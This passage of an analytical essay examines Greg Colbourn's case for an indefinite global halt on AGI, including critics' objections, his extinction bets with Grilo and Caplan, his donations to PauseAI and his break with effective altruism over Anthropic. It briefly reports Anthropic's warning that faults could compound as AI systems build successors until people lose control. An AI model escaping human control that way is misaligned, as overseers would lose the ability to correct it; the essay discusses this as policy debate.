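Gerald Monroe, who commented on her post, bet up to $1,000 that in the last 150 years no country or group of countries had effectively banned a technology that was very powerful and also profitable or militarily useful. Manheim replied that the world had replaced CFCs, chemicals with a huge range of uses, with more expensive substitutes, and had banned human cloning despite its medical promise. He admitted that neither was exactly what Monroe had in mind. Colbourn also lists both, along with the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. CFCs are the better precedent for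 giving up something useful, but industry had a substitute that did the same job. AGI has no such substitute, unless Colbourn is right that human scientists with narrower AI can deliver the same benefits a little later.

Belrose also expected a pause to stall alignment research. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, she wrote, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. They worked on theory and toy experiments, and much of that work came to nothing. Colbourn replied that hundreds of PhD students could work on existing models, for instance by studying their inner workings. He cited researchers who had told Alexander that they still had their hands full with GPT-4. His answer seems good, because a halt would leave researchers with every model built so far, which is much more than they had in 2019, and each new generation adds to what they can study. Studying existing models does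 not help with dangers that appear only in more capable systems, but Colbourn doesn't want anyone to build those systems.

Belrose also feared that a global halt could lead to tyranny if it succeeded. She put the chance of that at 30–40%, because she thought a successful halt would very likely need some form of world government. She put the chance of catastrophe from failed alignment at 1–2%. Manheim objected that "succeed" could mean anything from an ordinary treaty with inspectors to a world body with an army. He pointed out that countries had mostly contained nuclear weapons without creating a global dictatorship.

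Barnett reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. He estimated a 10–50% chance that governments would impose open-ended legal limits that delay advanced AI by more than ten years. A temporary pause could easily become such a limit. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany took its oldest reactors offline for a planned three months, and the shutdown became part of a permanent phase-out of nuclear power. Barnett also doubted that anyone could prove an AI system safe within decades, perhaps even centuries. Colbourn wants a halt with no end date, so he would not consider a long delay a risk of his proposal, but the possibility is relevant to his more reassuring talk of a few years.

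Barnett thought that sustaining a halt for decades would plausibly require a global police state. Governments cannot even agree to abolish tax havens, and a country that defied a halt on AI would stand to gain far more than a tax haven does. A commenter on *Deconfusing pauses* thought that a halt could last indefinitely only if all scientific progress stopped or somebody constantly watched every person and computer, and that either would itself be an existential catastrophe. Another commenter, under Barnett's post, replied that people and governments would almost certainly abandon the pause before accepting such surveillance. If so, a long halt is more likely to collapse than to lead to tyranny, a less frightening outcome in which Colbourn's plan would still fail.

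Colbourn responded to the fear of dictatorship by arguing that AI itself could centralise power, which made shutting it down more urgent. Barnett conceded that a global police state would be better than a global AI catastrophe if the catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he did not think anyone had shown that it was. Their disagreement about the halt therefore comes largely from their different views of the danger.

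Other critics worried about the campaign itself. In May 2023 Colbourn urged people to drop everything else, be less exacting in their work and consider civil disobedience, while watching for ways their efforts might backfire. A commenter thought that fear was getting in the way of sober analysis, and that pushing for a slowdown could provoke a backlash from people who want technology to advance faster. The commenter suggested that money and effort might do more good if spent on making the worst outcomes less likely in case no slowdown came. Colbourn said he felt like a character in *Don't Look Up*, a film about scientists who cannot get anyone to take an approaching comet seriously, and asked the commenter to name ten alternatives. As he saw it, either researchers solved alignment in time or the world paused. Even if he is right, that doesn't settle the commenter's question about how best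 to use additional money and time.

### The people alive now

The commenter riceissa agreed that AGI was probably close and dangerous, but thought campaigners were not being honest with the public about what people alive now would give up. Colbourn had compared building AGI now to driving through red lights to reach a dream holiday a few minutes earlier. riceissa replied that the people who stop at the lights might never get the holiday, because the halt might have to last for millions of years. As riceissa saw it, people alive now can choose either a 10% chance of utopia in their lifetimes and a 90% chance of extinction, or near-certain death from old age so that their descendants can have the utopia. riceissa would choose to wait but suspected that many people would rather take the gamble.

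titotal, who had also challenged Colbourn's account of the risk, thought that most of the probability lay between utopia and extinction. Colbourn instead suggested a pause of a few years or a decade, and said that scientists had basically solved ageing or would do so within about ten years.

riceissa had allowed that waiting is better even for people alive now if human scientists are more likely to cure ageing in time than an unpaused AI project is to go well. Colbourn claimed that this condition "easily" holds even if the chance of doom from AGI is only 1–10%. But then AGI goes well at least 90% of the time, so the chance of curing ageing without it, and soon enough, has to be higher still. With his own 90% chance of doom, a cure needs only a little better than a 10% chance. His answer to riceissa is plausible if he is right about doom, and requires extraordinary confidence in medicine if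 he isn't.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has since developed the argument from the interests of people alive now. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and compares superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". In his models, which allow for progress in safety research and for how much better life might become, even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. For Colbourn, pausing after AGI is too late, because he expects AGI to lead to superintelligence before anyone can use the pause.

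Bostrom also warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. One commenter under the paper replied that many of the dangers he lists, such as countries cheating or exempting their armed forces, are cases in which no pause really happened. That's true, but campaigners for a halt also have to consider how it is likely to work in practice.

### Does the case need 90%?

Colbourn has a separate argument for people who think the risk is low. With about eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths, which he rounds to a billion. He wrote that many people in AI and effective altruism would happily play Russian roulette for a shot at utopia, but that forcing everyone else to play without a democratic mandate is outrageous.

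John Halstead advised Colbourn to go further and argue from a risk of 1%, which few people would dispute and which still means 80 million expected deaths. Isaac Dunn, another commenter, said that Colbourn came across as overconfident and was relying on weak arguments for a high risk when he didn't need them. Colbourn granted that the case might work at 1%, but said that people who believed the risk was that high or higher weren't acting accordingly. He preferred to say what he believed, even if it sounded alarmist.

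Colbourn's argument about consent does not depend on the 90% figure. Few people would let a private company take even a 1% chance of killing everyone without asking them. Bostrom's analogy is open to the same objection, since surgeons need the patient's permission. But the argument shows only that people should be asked, and they might say yes. Colbourn cites polls in which the public does not want AI smarter than people, though he notes that they come mostly from the United States and that other countries may be keener. Belrose pointed out that public opinion in China is among the most optimistic about AI. A worldwide referendum might approve the risk Colbourn most wants to prevent, and on his own terms he would have to accept the result.

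Whether a halt is the best policy depends heavily on the size of the risk. If a successful halt has a 35% chance of ending in permanent tyranny, the middle of Belrose's range, and such tyranny is as bad as extinction, the halt has to cut the risk of extinction by more than 35 percentage points to be worthwhile. If tyranny is only a tenth as bad, the threshold falls to 3.5 points. A halt that worked could meet either threshold at Colbourn's 90% risk, but it would meet neither at Halstead's 1%, even before counting the harm of delaying cures and prosperity. Someone who believes the 1% figure can still support a halt, but only if they also believe that an ordinary treaty would be enough and that the chance of tyranny is therefore far below Belrose's estimate.

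## What has he staked on his view, and why did he leave effective altruism?

Colbourn has made two bets that he will lose if people are still alive on a given date, and he has given more than $300,000 to people campaigning for a halt. The donations are by far the larger stake, but the bets are easier to compare with his stated beliefs because they have odds and deadlines.

### The bet with Vasco Grilo

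Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect if they win. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, describes how he and Eliezer Yudkowsky solved this problem in 2017. The optimist pays first, and the pessimist pays back a larger sum if the world still exists at the deadline.

Vasco Grilo copied the arrangement. He had given mostly to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but had come to think that animal welfare was a better cause. He hoped to raise money for it from somebody very worried about AI. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, published on 4 June 2024, sets out the terms. Grilo paid €10,000 to PauseAI, a volunteer campaign for an international pause on the most powerful AI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000 in January 2028, adjusted for US inflation since April 2024. Grilo planned to give the money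 to The Humane League, which campaigns for farmed animals, and calculated that the bet would improve about 71,500 chicken-years of life.

He put the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year, which gave about a one in three million chance that extinction would cancel the debt. The bigger risk was that Colbourn wouldn't pay. He assumed that shares would have earned 5% a year above inflation, or about 20% over the term, so to do as well as shares he needed to expect to receive at least 60% of the repayment. He was confident of getting more than that.

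According to Grilo, Colbourn's median date for human extinction was a little after January 2028, and Colbourn agreed. With roughly even odds of having to repay €20,000, his expected repayment was about €10,000, the same amount PauseAI received. If he does have to pay, the money will have doubled in 3.67 years, equivalent to interest of about 21% a year above inflation (2^(1/3.67) ≈ 1.21).

Colbourn put extinction later in his other statements. In January 2024 he had given it a 50% chance by 2030, and in the discussion of the bet he gave humanity even odds of surviving the next five years. If that risk is spread evenly, the chance of extinction before the end of 2027 is about 39%, and he should have expected to lose about €2,000. He said he had made an exception on the timing to get the first such bet agreed, and would have been more comfortable with five years.

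Zach Stein-Perlman, a commenter, thought the bet was bad even if Colbourn was right about AI. Colbourn could instead borrow 10,000, give it to PauseAI and repay about 15,000 four years later. Extinction would cancel that debt too, so expecting doom gave him a reason to borrow but not to accept the bet's 21% interest rate.

Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, but he feared the rate might rise above 15% and he might lose the collateral. Even at a constant 15%, he would have owed about €16,700 after 3.67 years, compared with €20,000 plus inflation under the bet. He also argued that money in 2024 was worth far more to PauseAI than twice the amount in 2028. That is a good reason to raise money early, but the cheaper loan would have done that too.

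Colbourn readily said in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* that his main reason for betting was publicity. He wanted to show how serious he was, and to challenge people who dismissed the danger to risk their own money. One commenter thought it slightly bad to make a bet that loses money on average, present it as a statement of belief, and hope to recover the loss in publicity. Another agreed that this makes bets a worse guide to what people think. Colbourn denied that he expected to lose money, since he might never have to repay and he expected his investments to more than double if the world survived. But those investments could have grown just as much if he had taken out a loan instead.

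Colbourn would have preferred to bet against an "e/acc", someone who wants AI to advance as fast as possible, because a bet with someone who already takes AI risk seriously is a weaker signal. For about a year he had offered on X to bet up to $250,000, and by his account one person had accepted, for about $30. After Grilo's announcement, several forum users offered to bet against him, one of them for up to six figures. Guaranteeing payment was difficult. Colbourn had heard that a contract secured on his house probably wouldn't be enforceable, and locking up enough cryptocurrency to cover the debt would defeat the purpose, since he could donate it instead. He preferred to rely on his reputation. When a commenter asked why someone expecting the world to end would keep money back to repay a bet, Colbourn answered that burning the commons for short-term gain was the attitude that had caused the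 problem.

### If everyone is alive in 2028

If humanity survived to 2028, Colbourn would owe the money, and his view would be less likely but not refuted. Survival had a 50% chance under the view he agreed to and was nearly certain under Grilo's, so it should halve the odds a person gives Colbourn's view relative to Grilo's. Someone who started with a 20% chance that Colbourn was right, or odds of one to four, would end up at one to eight, or about 11%. Under the 39% figure, survival would count against him less.

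By early 2026, Colbourn's own forecasts implied that he would probably lose. He gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving that year and a 90% chance of killing everyone if it did, which puts the risk of extinction by the end of 2026 at about 9%. For the 2024 median still to hold, the risk in 2027 alone would have to be more than 40%.

That year he also made a bet with Caplan, an economist who scoffs at the idea of AI killing everyone. Caplan paid him $250, and Colbourn will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if there are still biological humans on the surface of the Earth on 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky had accepted the same terms in 2017. If Caplan wins, he will have doubled his money in twelve years with Yudkowsky and in under four with Colbourn, who will have paid interest of at least 19% a year above inflation.

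The deadline suits Colbourn's stated beliefs better than Grilo's did, but the sum is tiny. In 2024 Colbourn had argued that a bet had to be large to have any effect, and pointed out that Caplan and Yudkowsky already had a small one. Caplan says he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the last few years. Colbourn used Grilo's money to try to prevent the disaster, which makes at least as much sense as spending it on enjoyment for a person who thinks the world can still be saved.

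### The donations and what PauseAI has done with its money

By January 2024 Colbourn had given more than $150,000 to people and projects trying to slow AI down, mostly as seed money for individuals and projects too new to have formal organisations. That month, in *Funding circle aimed at slowing down AI*, he looked for four to six donors who would each commit about $100,000 over the year. They would discuss opportunities on a monthly call and then give separately. Colbourn wrote that he felt quite isolated as a donor in this field. He doesn't appear to have said publicly whether the circle got going.

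Around the end of 2024, Colbourn announced that he had given $180,000 to PauseAI's US and global organisations. He gave the US organisation one bitcoin through the funding site Manifund, and said that avoiding capital gains tax this way let him give about 32% more. He planned to give the global organisation a similar amount, which suggests about $90,000 each. PauseAI US had a budget of just under $300,000 a year, nearly all of it for three salaries. Its appeal raised $100,000, probably most of it from Colbourn.

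In his announcement, he called such efforts "pretty much the only way we're going to survive the next 5-10 years". Many forum users disagreed, and he admitted he had been too hyperbolic. He then put the figure at about 80%, leaving 20% for luck or for AGI taking longer than he expected. One commenter who disagreed with him about PauseAI still praised him for taking his beliefs seriously and giving a significant amount.

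Colbourn complains that the big AI safety funders spend overwhelmingly on alignment and control research, which he thinks will not produce results in time. PauseAI's accounts support the claim that pause advocacy gets little money. The global organisation had run on less than $600,000 from 2023 to mid-2026, and warned that it would run out of money in October. Jason, another donor to PauseAI US, also thought the work was underfunded, perhaps because of funders' ideology. But funders may give a cause little because they judge it unpromising, so a lack of money alone does not show that they are wrong.

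With that money, PauseAI's global organisation had built a presence in more than 15 countries. In February 2026 it helped organise a march of about 300 people in London, which it called the largest AI safety protest so far, and held a conference at the European Parliament that eight MEPs attended. One MEP told the campaigners that she agreed with them but needed to see more public support. These results are respectable for such a small budget, but Colbourn had thought a halt would require an outcry from more than 100 million people.

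PauseAI US asks for a treaty, but its case does not depend on getting one. It expects to do most of its good by making the public and politicians more willing to consider strict rules, including ones milder than a pause. That aim is reasonable, but progress toward it is hard to measure, and it falls well short of what Colbourn thinks survival requires. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a participant's account of a PauseAI conference and lobbying trip, describes meetings with congressional staff as hard to evaluate but apparently positive. The participant also found the campaign's strategy more reasonable than its online reputation suggested.

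Some critics object to the strategy. In *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, a forum discussion from November 2024, Matrice Jacobine wrote that PauseAI largely tries to emulate existing social movements. Another critic compared the cause to the anti-nuclear movement, which that critic thought did a lot of harm. The worry is that a broad movement will win whichever restrictions are easiest to pass, which may not be the ones that reduce the danger.

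Donors also have to choose between the two organisations. In late 2024 Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, told a prospective donor that her organisation was better run and that the global one had no full-time employees, but admitted she was biased. The global organisation has since hired a paid executive team. Colbourn said he was impressed with both organisations.

He has also defended Stop AI, which Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes as the most radical of the protest groups. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI. Colbourn argued afterwards that the group was clearly committed to non-violence because it had expelled Kirchner when he began talking about violence. Protest groups faced more questions in April 2026, when somebody tried to firebomb the home of OpenAI's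 chief executive, Sam Altman, as *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reported.

### The break over Anthropic

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, developed with close ties to effective altruism. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a forum post from early 2025, lists some of these ties. Many early and senior employees identified as effective altruists or had worked for the movement's organisations. The chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism sat on the trust that can, in theory, exercise significant control over the company.

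By spring 2026, effective altruists were expecting large donations from Anthropic's staff. abrahamrowe (2026), in *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, worried that this money was making the movement less demanding and more interested in power, as FTX's money had done before the exchange collapsed. abrahamrowe did not think Anthropic was committing fraud, and called many of its employees thoughtful and generous.

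Colbourn thought this was much too mild. On 27 May 2026 he commented that the company was "far far worse than FTX" because it was putting the entire world at risk of extinction, and that it was now leading the race. He told shareholders to sell and urged employees to resign with a big public statement. He said they shouldn't wait for the company to go public, since there was little point in having millions to donate if everyone was about to die. He wrote that he no longer considered himself an effective altruist because the movement's money and power were on Anthropic's side. He told the forum that his X biography now reads "Ex-EA (left over EA's anti-Pause, pro-Anthropic stance)".

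The comparison with FTX depends less on Colbourn's 90% figure than on whether the world is safer with Anthropic in the race or without it. If Anthropic's existence raises the chance of human extinction by only a tenth of a percentage point, the expected toll is eight million deaths, far worse than a financial fraud, but if it lowers the chance by that much, it saves as many lives in expectation. Colbourn assumes the world is safer without Anthropic and doesn't estimate how much risk would remain if the company closed.

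Ben West, a commenter in the same discussion, knew of few convincing cases of AI money corrupting people who had cared about safety. Most of the people he knew who went into building more capable models had been comfortable with the work from the start. He said that people who came to regret such work usually explained that they had known they disagreed with the leadership but thought leaving would be even worse. Colbourn answered that the corrupted people were "basically the whole of Anthropic". Another commenter, calebp, pointed out that thoughtful people who had been corrupted would still have good-sounding reasons for what they did, which makes Colbourn's accusation hard to prove or rule out.

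The usual argument for safety-minded people working at a leading AI company is that other companies will build the technology anyway, so it is better for some of the leading companies to be careful. If careful employees resign, the company may replace them with people who worry less. Selling shares probably achieves even less, because somebody else buys them, although the seller could give the proceeds to PauseAI. Colbourn's request for a public statement is more promising, because governments would find it difficult to ignore hundreds of well-paid specialists resigning and explaining why, even if the company replaced them all.

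Anthropic set out its own position on 4 June, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. In *When AI builds itself*, the company argues that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development. It expects that it would do so itself if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, and it promises to research the verification systems this would require. It argues that one company stopping alone would change who was in front but would not start the wider deliberation that is missing.

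Much of this resembles Colbourn's case. The company reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it adopted in May 2026, and warns that small faults in AI systems could compound as the systems build their successors, until people lose control. It also says that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. Colbourn has proposed answers to the first two. He wants the pause to start now and end only when experts agree or the world votes to resume. But Anthropic also says that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, which is a problem for his comparison between chips and uranium.

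Anthropic and Colbourn disagree most about what to do before an agreement exists. Anthropic intends to keep building, whereas Colbourn wants its staff to walk out now. If Anthropic really is in the lead, its closure would set the frontier back to the second company's level, perhaps by several months. That delay would be much more valuable if governments were close to agreeing a treaty. Anthropic's promise also commits it to little while nobody can verify a pause, so its work on verification will be better evidence of its intentions than the statement is.

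Colbourn's argument for a halt applies to every company trying to build AGI, and he doesn't appear to have made a separate case against OpenAI. He is particularly angry at Anthropic because of its place in effective altruism, a movement he belonged to for years. He attributes the movement's attitude to shareholdings in the company, and has said he hopes Dustin Moskovitz, one of the movement's largest funders, will "see the light in time".

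His description of the movement as "anti-Pause" is harder to defend. *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, another forum discussion, includes a poll of forum users in which 13% wanted nobody ever to build AGI, 26% wanted some form of pause immediately, and 21% wanted one if a particular event occurred or a threshold was reached. Only 5% wanted to speed AI up. A participant who had given $30,000 to PauseAI objected to being grouped with people who work on AI development. In the forum's 2024 vote on where to donate, PauseAI US was at one point the most popular of the groups working on existential risk, but it did not rank high enough overall to win any money. Forum users who answer polls may not be typical of the movement, but on this evidence Colbourn's complaint seems to fit its richest funders better than its ordinary members.
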